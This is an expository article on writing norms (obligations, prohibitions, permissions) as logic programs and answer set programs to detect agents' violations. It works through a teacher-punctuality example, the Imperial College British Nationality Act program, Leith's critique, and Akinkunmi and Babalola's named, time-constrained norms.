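# Logic programs for representing norms and detecting violations by agents

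## Norms, logic programs and the task of finding violations

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something under some condition. The agent can be a person, a company or a piece of software, and the norm can come from a statute, a contract, a university handbook or custom. A logic program is a set of facts and rules of the form "head if body", from which a computer derives conclusions. Since the early 1980s, researchers in computing and law have written norms as logic programs, some to work out what a statute implies for one person's case, and others to check whether the members of a group, often software agents that share a system, follow the group's rules.

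A program that checks for violations starts from the written rules and a record of what the agents did. From these it should derive what each agent had to do, and then list the violations. An agent commits a violation when it fails to do what an applicable norm requires or does what the norm forbids. For each violation, the program should report who broke which rule and on what occasion, since knowing only that a violation occurred is of little use.

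Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, give the example of a university norm that requires a teacher to arrive no later than 10 minutes into a class. If a class starts at 10:00, a teacher who signs in at 10:07 has complied, and one who signs in at 10:14 has violated the norm. A clerk can judge this quickly, but only because the clerk already knows which room the class meets in, who teaches it, that walking into another building at 10:05 does not count, and that the rule was in force that day. All of this has to be written down for a program. An empty log is hard even for the clerk to interpret, because the teacher may never have come or may have come and forgotten to sign.

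### Facts, rules and negation

Here is a complete logic program:

```
teaches(ada, logic).
attends(ben, logic).
taught_by(X, Y) :- attends(X, C), teaches(Y, C).
```

The first two lines are facts, and the third is a rule. The rule's conclusion, called its head, is to the left of `:-`, which means "if". Its conditions, called its body, are to the right, separated by commas that mean "and". A fact is a rule with an empty body. Words in lower case name particular things. Capital letters are variables, which the computer may replace with any name, as long as it uses the same name everywhere that letter occurs in the rule. With `ben` for X, `logic` for C and `ada` for Y, both conditions match facts, so the computer derives `taught_by(ben, ada)`.

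A program without negation, like this one, has one intended meaning. Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, describe it as the program's unique minimal model, which is the smallest set of statements that makes every rule true. For the three lines above, this model contains the two facts and the conclusion. Prolog, the oldest of the widely used logic programming languages, starts from a question and works backwards from heads to bodies, while answer set solvers such as Clingo compute whole sets of conclusions.

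Negation makes things more interesting, and most of the trouble with norms comes from it.

```
room(r1). room(r2).
booked(r1).
free(R) :- room(R), not booked(R).
```

The computer cannot derive `booked(r2)`, so it treats that statement as false and concludes `free(r2)`. This is negation as failure. If the fact `booked(r2)` is added, the computer no longer concludes `free(r2)`, whereas in ordinary mathematics an extra axiom never removes a theorem. Rules with exceptions need this behaviour because the general rule applies until somebody establishes the exception. Negation as failure relies on the closed world assumption, that whatever the program cannot derive is false. This assumption is fine for a booking system as long as people enter their bookings.

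Answer set programs also have strong negation, which they mark with a minus sign and which needs positive evidence that something is not so.

```
room(r1). room(r2).
-booked(r1).
free(R) :- room(R), -booked(R).
```

Now the program concludes only that r1 is free. There is no information about r2 either way, and a missing booking no longer counts as proof that r2 is free. In the teacher's case, `not arrived` holds whenever the log has no entry for the arrival, while `-arrived` holds only if an entry records that the teacher did not come. A checker that uses `not` will therefore report a violation by a punctual teacher whose card reader broke, and one that requires `-` will miss every absence that nobody recorded.

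### Answer sets and constraints

Negation as failure can also leave a program with more than one reasonable reading.

```
monday :- not tuesday.
tuesday :- not monday.
```

A logic program can contain two rules, one saying that a meeting is on Monday unless it is on Tuesday, and the other that it is on Tuesday unless it is on Monday. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), where ASP stands for answer set programming, describes such a pair as an even loop, which is used to generate several possible worlds. Each world is an answer set, a consistent set of conclusions that the program supports. This program has two answer sets, {monday} and {tuesday}.

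*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems* (2025) gives the exact definition of an answer set as a test on a candidate set S. The test first deletes every rule with a condition `not a` where a is in S, because that condition fails. It then removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules, because they succeed. The resulting program contains no negation as failure, and S is an answer set exactly when it is a minimal model of that program. For S = {monday}, the test deletes the second rule, which needs `not monday`, and reduces the first to the fact `monday`. The minimal model of that fact is {monday}, which is S, so the candidate passes. {tuesday} passes in the same way. {monday, tuesday} fails because the test deletes both rules, and the minimal model of an empty program is the empty set.

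The test rests on the idea that an answer set contains only what the rules compel one to believe. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) quotes a textbook example by Gelfond and Kahl in which the set {q(a), p(b), q(b)} satisfies every rule of a program but is not an answer set, because nothing in the rules forces anyone to believe q(b).

An integrity constraint is a rule with no head. It rules out any answer set in which its body holds.

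```
monday :- not tuesday.
tuesday :- not monday.
:- monday.
```

Only {tuesday} remains. Adding a fourth line, `:- tuesday.`, would leave the program with no answer set. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* treats the constraint `:- monday.` as shorthand for the ordinary rule `ic :- monday, not ic.` When `monday` holds, a candidate set without `ic` fails because the rule produces `ic`, and a candidate set with `ic` fails because it deletes the only rule that could have produced `ic`.

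If a norm is written as a constraint, such as `:- late(T).` for the teacher, the program has no answer set once the log with the 10:14 arrival is added. The solver then reports only that the program is inconsistent, and derives neither the teacher's name nor the rule the teacher broke. Constraints suit what cannot happen, such as one teacher being in two rooms at once, but norms can be violated, as Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) observe in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. A program that detects lateness must therefore still have an answer set when a teacher is late. One way to achieve this is with weak constraints, which a solver may violate at a stated penalty.

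### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Norms come in three basic types. An obligation requires an agent to do something; for example, the teacher must arrive by 10:10. A prohibition requires an agent not to do something; in one example that Akinkunmi and Babalola encode, a student may not enter an examination more than 30 minutes after it has started. A permission leaves an agent free to do something; for example, university staff may wear their identity cards on duty.

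Deontic logic is the family of logics with operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that". Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, defines prohibition and permission in terms of obligation, as Kowalski and Satoh explain. If O p means "p is obligatory", then "p is forbidden" is O not-p, and "p is permitted" is not O not-p. Akinkunmi and Babalola do something similar in their programs, but they keep both obligation and prohibition as basic. They treat permission to act as a negated prohibition and permission not to act as a negated obligation, and note that nobody can violate either kind of permission.

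An agent can break two types of norm, prohibitions and obligations. A single log entry, such as a student entering the hall at minute 40, is enough to show that an agent broke a prohibition. To show that an agent broke an obligation, one must check the whole log up to the deadline and find no suitable entry. Negation as failure, which assumes a complete record, therefore matters much more for obligations.

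The word "may" does not always grant a permission in this sense. Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo (2021), in *Logical English for Legal Applications*, encode a standard contract for financial derivatives, under which a party "may" designate an early end to the deal if the other side defaults. They read this as a power. If a party with the power designates a date, the deal ends on that date. An announcement by a party without it has no effect, but arguably doesn't break any rule.

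### Norms that define a status and norms of conduct

Akinkunmi and Babalola distinguish qualification norms from norms of conduct, following a 1990 survey by Marek Sergot. Qualification norms define legal properties and relationships, such as who is a citizen, what counts as a valid contract, or who is the teacher of a class. Norms of conduct define how an agent should behave in given circumstances. A violation is a difference between the behaviour a norm requires and the behaviour the agent chooses, so only norms of conduct can be violated.

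Other writers use the names constitutive and regulative norms for much the same pair. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the shop's manager. This constitutive norm does not forbid anything. A separate, regulative norm bans stealing, and it relies on the constitutive norm to establish which acts count as stealing. LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules, builds this distinction into its syntax. According to *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning* (2022), its constitutive statements cannot have an operator such as "obligatory" in the head, while its prescriptive statements express norms of conduct.

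The head of a rule, its conclusion, shows whether anyone can break the rule. A person can break a rule that concludes "X must arrive by 10:10" but not one that concludes "X is a teacher of class C". A working checker usually needs both kinds of rule, because it has to determine who the teacher is before it can apply a deadline to anyone.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

The best-known logic program for a statute consists almost entirely of qualification norms. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London turned most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that Prolog could run. The group chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, still free of case law. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and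 August of that year without expert legal help. By December, the part on acquiring citizenship, about 150 rules, was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that the whole Act would need about 500 rules.

Section 1(1) makes a child a British citizen if the birth takes place in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act came into force (1 January 1983), and if at that time the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. In the notation used above, the group's rules for it come to this:

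```
acquires(X, D, s1_1) :- born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, D),
                        in_force(D), qualifying_parent(X, D).
qualifying_parent(X, D) :- parent(Z, X), citizen(Z, D, S).
qualifying_parent(X, D) :- parent(Z, X), settled_in_uk(Z, D).
parent(Z, X) :- mother(Z, X).
parent(Z, X) :- father(Z, X).
```

The "or" of the statute has become two rules with the same head. The date D and the label `s1_1` were not in the first draft, whose head was simply "x is a British citizen". Then the group reached section 1(3), which concerns people who are not citizens under the earlier subsections, and found that the program had to keep track of when, and under which section, a person became one. Much of the work went like this. Another rule connects acquiring citizenship with having it:

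```
citizen(X, D, S) :- alive(X, D), acquires(X, D1, S),
                    D >= D1, not ceased(X, D1, D).
```

The last condition uses negation as failure, so a citizen stays a citizen unless the program can derive a loss of citizenship between the two dates.

In the group's sample session, a user asks whether Peter is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The system works backwards through the rules and prompts the user for any facts it cannot derive. Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, and his father is William. The system establishes William's citizenship from his status on 31 December 1982, the day before the Act took effect. It then checks that Peter has neither renounced nor lost his citizenship, confirms that he is a citizen under section 1(1), and displays the chain of rules on request.

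Section 1(2) was harder. It treats newborn infants found abandoned in the country as meeting the conditions of section 1(1) unless someone shows the contrary. The rule therefore needs a double negative, because the infant qualifies if the program fails to show that the parents did not qualify. Prolog had only negation as failure. If both negatives mean failure, then for an infant with unknown parents the program cannot show that they qualified, concludes that they did not, and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result. The group worked around this by using substitutes such as "born outside the U.K." for "not born in the U.K.", and by putting questions about the parents' status to the user. With strong negation, the condition can be written as `not -qualifying_parent(X, D)`.

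The group mostly acknowledged the program's limits. A later review, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), classes the program as a proof of concept and stresses that it leaves the user to interpret vague terms such as "good character", which only courts and tribunals can interpret authoritatively. A program that looks for violations has the same problem whenever a norm depends on a word like "reasonable".

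The program contains no notion of violation and does not need one, because every head in the rules above is a status or a relationship. If Peter's parents had not qualified, section 1(1) would not have applied to him, and nobody would have done anything wrong. The "shall" in "shall be a British citizen" puts no duty on the child or on anyone else. Akinkunmi and Babalola rewrite the older rule of citizenship by birth as an obligation on the government to grant it, which the government could then fail to fulfil. That is a different rule, because under section 1(1) the child is a citizen whether or not an official does anything.

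The Act does contain norms of conduct, though. It creates offences, which the translation left out, and section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that its continuation is not conducive to the public good. *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, a 1989 paper by Kowalski, one of the group, shows how easily such a norm can be misrepresented. If it is written as an ordinary rule, "the Secretary is satisfied if the Secretary deprives", the program can derive from any deprivation that the Secretary was satisfied, so the rule constrains nobody. The paper instead treats the norm as an integrity constraint, so that a deprivation without the required satisfaction makes the program inconsistent, which signals a violation. An extra condition in the bodies of the rules that allow deprivation can also replace the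 constraint.

A signal of inconsistency is enough to stop a bad decision before anyone takes it. It is much less helpful for a breach that has already happened, where other rules depend on knowing exactly what went wrong. The loan agreement that Kowalski and colleagues encode is of this sort: the borrower owes 550 dollars on 1 June 2015 and 525 a year later, and missing a payment has consequences of its own. Their program has a separate rule for the failure, roughly as follows:

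```
fails(borrower, O, D) :- obligation(O, pay(A, D)), not paid(A, D).
```

When a borrower misses a payment, the program now derives an ordinary conclusion containing a date and a named obligation. The program stays consistent, and its other rules can use this conclusion, for instance to give the borrower two days after the lender's notice to correct the missed payment.

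## Turning a written rule into a program rule

The loan program can report a missed payment because it keeps what the borrower owes apart from what the borrower pays. Whoever translates a norm has to decide whether to make that separation, and the decision comes down mostly to what goes in the head of the rule. There are four main options. To compare them on the teacher's norm, start with three lines that every version shares:

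```
teacher(ada, c1).
arrived(ada, c1, 14).
on_time(T, C) :- arrived(T, C, M), M <= 10.
```

Ada teaches class c1 and arrived 14 minutes after it started. A negative number means that a teacher arrived early. The third line defines being on time, but nothing so far requires Ada to be on time.

### The act itself as the head

A very literal translation of "a teacher arrives on time" is this:

```
on_time(T, C) :- teacher(T, C).
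```

The computer derives `on_time(ada, c1)` from the fact that Ada is the teacher, whatever the log records. The program doesn't become inconsistent, because no rule excludes being on time and arriving at minute 14. If someone adds a rule that looks for teachers who were not on time, it will never find one, because the program describes a university where every teacher complies.

This head is right for definitions, and it is also useful when the computer controls the thing that is supposed to act. LPS, a language that Kowalski and others developed from logic programming, has beliefs of the form "conclusion if conditions" and, separately, goals of the form "if antecedent then consequent". When a goal's antecedent becomes true, the computer issues commands to make the consequent true. "If a class starts, its room is open" works as a goal for a computer that operates the locks, but such a goal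 doesn't work for Ada because the computer can't control her.

### No head

An integrity constraint rules out the breach:

```
:- teacher(T, C), not on_time(T, C).
```

When Ada, a teacher, arrives late at minute 14, the program has no answer set, so it gives no results for the rest of the staff either.

Still, a prohibition often reads most naturally as a constraint, and Kowalski's 1989 analysis of section 40(5) of the British Nationality Act shows why. Subsections (1) and (3) each describe a situation in which the Secretary of State may deprive a person X of citizenship. Subsection (5) forbids this unless the Secretary is satisfied about the public good. Let A stand for "the Secretary may deprive X", B for one of the two situations, and C for "the Secretary is satisfied about X". Subsections (1) and (3) have the form "A if B", and subsection (5) has the form "not (A and not C)".

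In classical logic, "not (A and not C)" is equivalent to "C if A", since both are false only when A is true and C is false. So a translator might reasonably write subsection (5) as an ordinary rule:

```
satisfied(X) :- deprived(X).
```

The program rule `satisfied(X) :- deprived(X)` constrains nobody. If the Secretary deprives Peter of citizenship out of spite and a clerk enters `deprived(peter)`, the program derives `satisfied(peter)`. A rule produces its head whenever its body holds, whereas a constraint only tests what the facts and the other rules have produced. The translator has to choose between a rule and a constraint, and the logical formula alone does not determine which to use.

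Another tempting translation adds a rule with a negative conclusion, "not A if not C", to "A if B", but the computer then derives both A and not A when a person fits subsection (1) and the Secretary is not satisfied about them. Kowalski points out that the Act already settles this conflict. Subsections (1) and (3) begin with the words "subject to the provisions of this section", so A has to be withdrawn and the Secretary's opinion stays as it is.

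Once it is clear which conclusion gives way, the translator can compile the constraint into the rules that produce that conclusion, and "A if B" becomes "A if B and C":

```
may_deprive(X) :- situation_1(X), satisfied(X).
may_deprive(X) :- situation_3(X), satisfied(X).
```

The constraint is now unnecessary because the program can't derive A without C. In 1989 there was a strong practical reason to compile constraints into rules, since Kowalski notes that logic programming systems didn't check constraints at all. He still thought the constraint was the more natural statement of the law, closer to a specification than to a program. Answer set solvers now check constraints directly, so the main reason to compile is that the program keeps its answer set.

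The letter A does double duty in this analysis, though. "May deprive" is a permission that the program derives, while an actual deprivation is an event that someone enters. The compiled rules withhold the permission and have no effect on a Secretary who goes ahead anyway. Catching that takes one more line:

```
unlawful(X) :- deprived(X), not may_deprive(X).
```

Peter's case now produces `unlawful(peter)`, and the program remains consistent.

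Compiling does not always work. Section 50(5) provides that a person does not count as ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom while there in breach of the immigration laws. The Act never fully defines "ordinarily resident", so the user supplies that information, and there is no rule with this conclusion to which a translator could add a condition. Kowalski calls it an exception without any rules. The way round it is to add the condition wherever another rule uses residence, for example in the definition of being settled:

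```
settled(X) :- resident(X), not in_breach(X), other_conditions(X).
```

A user can still wrongly enter that somebody is resident, but the program draws no conclusions from the entry. However, a long statute may use a term in many places, which are harder to find than the few rules that define it. Neither method handles provisions such as section 44(3), which preserves the jurisdiction of the courts. None of the Act's other rules mention that jurisdiction, so Kowalski concludes that logic programs also need explicit constraints.

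The teacher's norm is like section 50(5), because arrivals come from the log and no rule concludes that Ada arrived. A translator could put the condition into a rule that uses punctuality, such as one for pay:

```
paid_for(T, C) :- teacher(T, C), on_time(T, C).
```

Ada then loses her pay for the class, but the norm has changed, because punctuality is now a condition for payment. A teacher who chooses to sleep in and go unpaid has not violated it. In his paper, Kowalski is confident that prohibitions can be constraints but leaves open whether obligations can be too. In his later work, obligations are goals that the best models of a program make true.

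### The obligation as the head

The third option is to conclude that Ada has to arrive:

```
obl(T, arrive(C)) :- teacher(T, C).
viol(T, arrive(C)) :- obl(T, arrive(C)), not on_time(T, C).
```

Inside the brackets, `arrive(C)` names an action and does not mean that anybody arrived. The computer derives `obl(ada, arrive(c1))` and `viol(ada, arrive(c1))` from Ada's record, and the program still has an answer set. If Ada had come at minute 7, only the obligation would follow. *Logical English*, the controlled language of Kowalski and colleagues, allows a whole sentence in the brackets, so one can write that it is obligatory that a given party does a given thing.

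The obligation and the act are now separate statements, and either can hold without the other. Other rules in the program can remove this separation. *Abductive Logic Programming for normative reasoning and ontologies*, by Gavanelli, Lamma and colleagues, uses a system that marks events that happened with H, events that should happen with E, and events that should not happen with EN. "John answers" and "John should answer" are therefore different formulas. But the system also has a rule that rejects any set of conclusions containing both EN and H for the same event. As the paper acknowledges, "John should not smoke" is then equivalent in practice to "John does not smoke". Adding the constraint `:- obl(T, arrive(C)), not on_time(T, C).` to the teacher program would have the same effect, and the program would again have no answer set when the teacher is late.

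What this head cannot express is which norm Ada broke. Suppose a building rule also requires whoever holds the key to a classroom to be there within 10 minutes of the start, and Ada holds the key:

```
keyholder(ada, c1).
obl(T, arrive(C)) :- keyholder(T, C).
```

The computer can now derive `obl(ada, arrive(c1))` in two ways, but an answer set is a set, so it contains the statement only once. It also contains only one violation. The output therefore does not show whether Ada broke the teaching rule, the building rule or both, and it would stay the same if the university repealed the building rule.

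### The obligation with the norm's name

The remedy is an extra argument in the head:

```
obl(T, arrive(C), ob101) :- teacher(T, C).
obl(T, arrive(C), key7) :- keyholder(T, C).
viol(T, arrive(C), N) :- obl(T, arrive(C), N), not on_time(T, C).
```

Ada's late arrival now produces two violations, one of `ob101` and one of `key7`. Akinkunmi and Babalola, who label the teacher's norm OB101, give two reasons for naming norms. An agent trying to obey the rules needs to know which one it broke, and a program can only record when a norm came into force or lapsed if it can refer to the norm. Akinkunmi and Babalola's rule head is longer, with five parts that include the triggering situation and the time limit.

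They also argue that the usual "effect if condition" form makes it impossible to identify the norm. Their example is a seller who must supply an order within 48 hours of receiving confirmation of payment. The notation they criticise can express that the seller failed to supply this order on time, but not that the seller broke the 48-hour rule. That is true of the notation as it stands, but "impossible" is too strong, because their own rules also have the form "head if body" and identify the norm with a label in the head. Sergot and colleagues had put section numbers in the heads of their citizenship rules more than thirty years earlier, for similar reasons.

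### Choosing a head

A rule that only defines something should have what it defines as its head. If people can break a rule but the program checks each act beforehand and can refuse it, the rule can be written as a constraint or compiled as a condition into the rules that give permission. If the program reports on what people have already done, the rule needs an obligation in its head.

| Head | What follows when Ada arrives at minute 14 | Suitable use |
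|---|---|---|
| `on_time(T, C)` | Ada was on time | Definitions, and devices that the computer controls |
| None | No answer set | Vetting a proposal before anyone acts on it |
| `obl(T, arrive(C))` | Ada had to arrive and was late | Reports where only one norm can require each action |
| `obl(T, arrive(C), ob101)` | Ada had to arrive under ob101 and broke it | Reports where several norms overlap, or where norms change |

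When in doubt, it is safer to include the name as an argument. An unused argument does little harm, whereas adding it later means editing every rule that mentions the obligation. Sergot and colleagues ran into this problem with the Nationality Act. They first wrote "X is a parent of Y", and then found that under section 47 an illegitimate child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Since a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, parenthood had to have a date, and they had to change every rule with "parent" in its conditions. They write that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was largely a matter of luck, and usually depended on the form they happened to choose at the start.

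### Mistakes in translation

A rule with the right head can still misstate the norm. Akinkunmi and Babalola's own version of the teacher's norm appears to contain a slip. The English text requires a teacher to arrive on time or no later than 10 minutes into the class. Their time condition requires the arrival to end between the start of the class and 10 minutes after it, or `M >= 0, M <= 10` in the notation used here. A teacher who walks in at 9:55 has an M of -5, so they fail the condition and, by the paper's definition of violation, have broken the norm.

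The lower limit prevents an old action of the same type from satisfying a new obligation. Akinkunmi and Babalola criticise an earlier notation for allowing this, because it represents an obligation as only an action and a deadline. Without a lower limit, Monday's visit to the room could count as Wednesday's arrival. The handbook does not give an earliest time because human readers do not need one. A translator has to supply one or record which class each arrival was for, as the facts about Ada do.

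Other mistakes come from small words. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991) report in *Hierarchical formalizations* that Layman Allen, who proposed putting legislation into logical form in the 1950s, was especially worried about "unless" and about the difference between "if" and "if and only if". They also show how a correct rule can soon become wrong. One British pension went to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, which meant 65 for men and 60 for women. In August 1978, an expert might well have said that men over 95 and women over 90 could claim it. A program with those numbers would have been wrong within a year, because eligibility depends on date of birth. Routen and Bench-Capon conclude that the program should follow the text section by section. A reader can then compare each rule with its source, and when Parliament amends a section, the programmer knows which rule to change.

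Translating a written rule into a program can also reveal gaps in the rule. The Nationality Act treats an abandoned newborn as a citizen unless someone shows otherwise. Sergot and colleagues noticed that if the parents are found years later and turn out not to qualify, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The Act has no provision for this, and its drafters seem not to have considered it.

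Sergot and colleagues report no error rate for their translation, and they ran only a limited number of test cases, mostly on the citizenship of real and invented people. A syntax check finds none of the mistakes described here, whether a student, a lawyer or a language model wrote the rules, because all of these programs run. Test cases with known answers can find them. Five are enough for the teacher's norm: arrivals at minutes -5, 7, 10 and 14, and no arrival at all. Only the last two should produce a violation. The rule that concludes that every teacher is on time fails both of them, the lower limit of zero fails on the early arrival, and writing `M < 10` instead of `M <= 10` fails at minute 10.

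### Leith's attack on legal logic programming

Using test cases means assuming that someone knows the right answers. Leith, the best-known critic of legal logic programming, denied that the law makes these so easy to find. His *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, published in *The Computer Journal* in December 1986, attacked the Imperial College group. The dispute reached *The Guardian* the following spring, and Kowalski replied there. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) gives his side of the dispute and revisits the old arguments.

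Sergot and colleagues wrote statutes as "if ... then" rules, and Leith objects that logicians themselves consider "if ... then" a bad reading of the corresponding logical symbol. But that objection concerns the conditional of classical logic. The "if" of a logic program only lets the computer infer a rule's head from its body. Given "X is a citizen if X qualifies" and the information that X is not a citizen, classical logic supports the inference that X does not qualify, but the logic program does not. Leith also wrongly calls these rules counterfactuals. Sergot and colleagues treat real counterfactuals, such as "would have become a citizen but for having died", as a separate and awkward problem. The rule Leith criticizes is their first draft of section 1(1), which they call inadequate and replace in the same paper.

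In the 1989 paper, Kowalski objects that negation as failure turns every "if" into "if and only if", whether or not the legislature meant that. He suggests that programmers declare which definitions are complete and use `not` only with those. The teacher program has the same weakness. If the university also accepts a teacher who opens the class by video, but no rule covers this, `not on_time` succeeds and the program wrongly classifies the teacher as a violator.

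Leith's main argument is that lawyers do not apply an agreed core of rules, because each side argues for its own reading of the law and its own version of the facts. He imagines two litigants in court, each with a printout that declares them the winner. Barristers whom he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules, and one said that almost every case depends on the judge.

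Part of the reply is that the group had claimed less than this. Sergot and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed the simulation of legal reasoning and aimed only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. For vague terms, they accepted conditional answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Routen and Bench-Capon say they know of nobody who considers deduction a complete model of legal reasoning. Still, Leith had some grounds for his impression. He quotes Kowalski, who in 1980 called first-order predicate logic the only language suitable for representing information.

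A program can also contain more than one reading of a rule. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) recommends programs with a single fixed interpretation for routine administration, and programs with several conflicting interpretations for advising citizens and testing proposed laws. Suppose Ada entered the room at minute 8 and began to teach at minute 14, and the handbook does not explain "arrive". These lines replace the earlier record and definition:

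```
did(ada, c1, enter, 8).
did(ada, c1, teach, 14).
reading(enter) :- not reading(teach).
reading(teach) :- not reading(enter).
on_time(T, C) :- reading(R), did(T, C, R, M), M <= 10.
```

The program has two answer sets. Ada complies in the one where arriving means entering the room, and violates the norm in the one where it means starting to teach. The same program now produces both of Leith's printouts, and each shows the reading it depends on. Somebody still has to choose between the readings. In court the judge does, and the case may depend entirely on that choice. Leith's argument has much less force for a university that wrote the handbook, or for the operator of a platform for software agents, because either can announce what "arrive" means.

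Disputes over facts are harder to handle this way. A program can list the possible readings of a word because there are few of them, but it needs a record of what happened. If Ada insists that she was in the room at minute 8 and that the card reader failed, no choice of rule head will settle whether she was there.

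## Giving a norm a name, a triggering situation and a time limit

The head `obl(T, arrive(C), ob101)` contains an agent, an act and the name of a norm, but the 10-minute limit is in the definition of `on_time`. If the building rule gave key holders 15 minutes, the program would need a second definition of punctuality and a second rule for violations. The head also has no separate argument for the occasion, which can be identified only because `arrive(C)` happens to include the class. Akinkunmi and Babalola put the occasion and the time limit into the head, so that the same few rules can test every norm against the log.

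### Clock times and triggering conditions

Akinkunmi and Babalola sort norms of conduct by what triggers them. A low-level norm has a fixed clock time, as in "no parking here between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m." A high-level norm has a triggering condition and a time set relative to it, as in "no parking here from when it starts to rain until 15 minutes after it stops". The teacher's norm is high-level because it covers any class at any hour. A diary entry requiring Ada to be in room 4 by 10:10 on Monday is low-level.

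They prefer high-level norms because an agent that has only low-level ones depends on somebody else to work out the times. This is a fair complaint about a software agent that receives a list of deadlines and nothing more. It is weaker as a complaint about notation. They criticise King and colleagues, for instance, for writing an obligation as just an action and a deadline, but a programmer can use that notation as the head of a rule with a triggering condition:

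```
obl(arrive(V), G + 10) :- class(C), venue(C, V), begin(C, G).
```

The high-level rule produces only low-level conclusions. The problem is that a conclusion such as `obl(arrive(room4), 610)` doesn't identify the class or the norm it came from.

### The five parts of the head

Here is their version of the teacher's norm, in the notation used so far:

```
normpos(A, obl(arrive(V)), S,
        and(le(e, tdisp(b, 10)), ge(e, b)), ob101) :-
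    fully(occurring(E), S), event_type(E, class),
    holds(venue(E, V), S), holds(role(A, teacher), S).
```

The head contains the agent A, the obligation, the situation S, the time constraint and the norm's name. For a prohibition, `pro` replaces `obl`. The body describes the situation: a class E is taking place in it, V is the room, and A is the teacher. With times in minutes after midnight, a class from 10:00 to 11:00 runs from 600 to 660:

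```
fully(occurring(c1), s1).      event_type(c1, class).
holds(venue(c1, room4), s1).   holds(role(ada, teacher), s1).
begin(s1, 600).                end(s1, 660).
```

From these facts the computer derives one norm token, the application of `ob101` to Ada in situation s1. Next week's class will be a new situation, and the same rule will produce a new token from it. In the later paper *A Norm Enforcement Mechanism for a Time-Constrained Conditional Normative Framework* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2021), a norm consists of an obligation or prohibition, a time constraint, a property of situations, a role and a name. A token exists for an agent and a situation if and only if the situation has the norm's property and the agent plays the norm's role in it.

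### One situation for each occasion

A situation is a state of the world with a time span. The program describes it with fluents, which are statements that can be true in one situation and false in another. The relation `holds(F, S)` means the fluent F partially describes S, so F is true in S but other things may be too. The relation `fully(F, S)`, written `Holds**` in the paper, means F completely describes S, so nothing is true in S except what F implies.

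Requiring a complete description prevents double counting. Suppose it rains all through Ada's class, and somebody has also entered a situation s9 for "the class and the rain", from 600 to 660. The class takes place in s9 too, and Ada is its teacher. If the body of `ob101` required only a partial description, s9 would also trigger the norm, and being late once would count as two violations. But the class does not completely describe s9, because a class does not imply rain, so s9 does not trigger the norm.

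Akinkunmi and Babalola give axioms for these relations in ordinary first-order logic, but one of the axioms is too strong. They describe it as giving a situation the same time span as the event that describes it, but they write it as an equivalence, so an event also takes place in every situation that has the same time span. Suppose Ben teaches class c2 in room 5, also from 600 to 660. Then c2 takes place in s1, and since c2 implies that Ben is a teacher, Ben is a teacher in s1. But another axiom allows exactly one teacher in a situation that a class completely describes, so two simultaneous classes with different teachers contradict the axioms. Keeping only the direction of the equivalence that they describe in words removes the contradiction.

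None of this affects a program that leaves out the axioms and has one situation for each class. The 2021 definition, which has a property and a role, doesn't mention complete descriptions.

Tying an obligation to the event that triggered it is an older idea than this formalism. Abrahams and Bacon (2002), in *The Life and Times of Identified, Situated, and Conflicting Norms*, give the example of John, who borrows the same library book on 1 June and on 1 July and has 14 days to return it each time. He returns it on 3 June, but in July his dog eats it. Standard deontic logic writes both obligations as O A, where A means "John returns the book". A has been true since June, so the July breach goes undetected. Abrahams and Bacon instead identify each obligation by the general norm together with the borrowing that triggered it. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full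 Edition)* (2017) also creates a separate instance of a norm each time an action triggers it, and counts the deadline from the end of that action.

Abrahams and Bacon noticed a further problem. If Peter orders two pizzas from Sue on the same night, in separate orders, a single delivery seems to satisfy both obligations. Abrahams and Bacon therefore also record which order each delivery is for. Akinkunmi and Babalola's rules don't record this, so any action of the right type within the time limit satisfies a token, and one action can satisfy two tokens. Their example of a seller avoids this problem because the action, `supply(o)`, includes the order. If a programmer writes `deliver(pizza)`, one delivery will satisfy both of Sue's obligations.

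### Time constraints

A time constraint compares a point in the action with a point in the situation. `b` and `e` are the beginning and end of an interval, and `tdisp(b, 10)` is the point 10 units after the beginning. The comparisons `eq`, `lt`, `le`, `gt` and `ge` mean equal, less than, less than or equal, greater than, and greater than or equal. Their first argument always refers to the action and their second to the situation, so `le(e, tdisp(b, 10))` holds if the action ends no later than 10 minutes after the situation begins. The functions `and` and `or` combine constraints.

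The parking rule for rainy days depends on both ends of an interval, so a notation with one deadline per obligation can't express it. The situation is the rain, the prohibition is `pro(park)`, and the constraint is `and(le(b, tdisp(e, 15)), ge(e, b))`. The prohibition covers any stay that begins no later than 15 minutes after the rain ends and ends no earlier than the rain begins. If it rains from 14:00 to 15:00, any stay that touches the period from 14:00 to 15:15 breaks the rule.

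To the computer, a constraint is only a term, so the program needs rules that say when a pair of intervals satisfies it. Here J is the action and K the situation:

```
sat(J, K, and(C, D)) :- sat(J, K, C), sat(J, K, D).
sat(J, K, or(C, D)) :- sat(J, K, C).
sat(J, K, or(C, D)) :- sat(J, K, D).
sat(J, K, le(e, tdisp(b, N))) :- end(J, F), begin(K, G), F <= G + N.
sat(J, K, ge(e, b)) :- end(J, F), begin(K, G), F >= G.
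```

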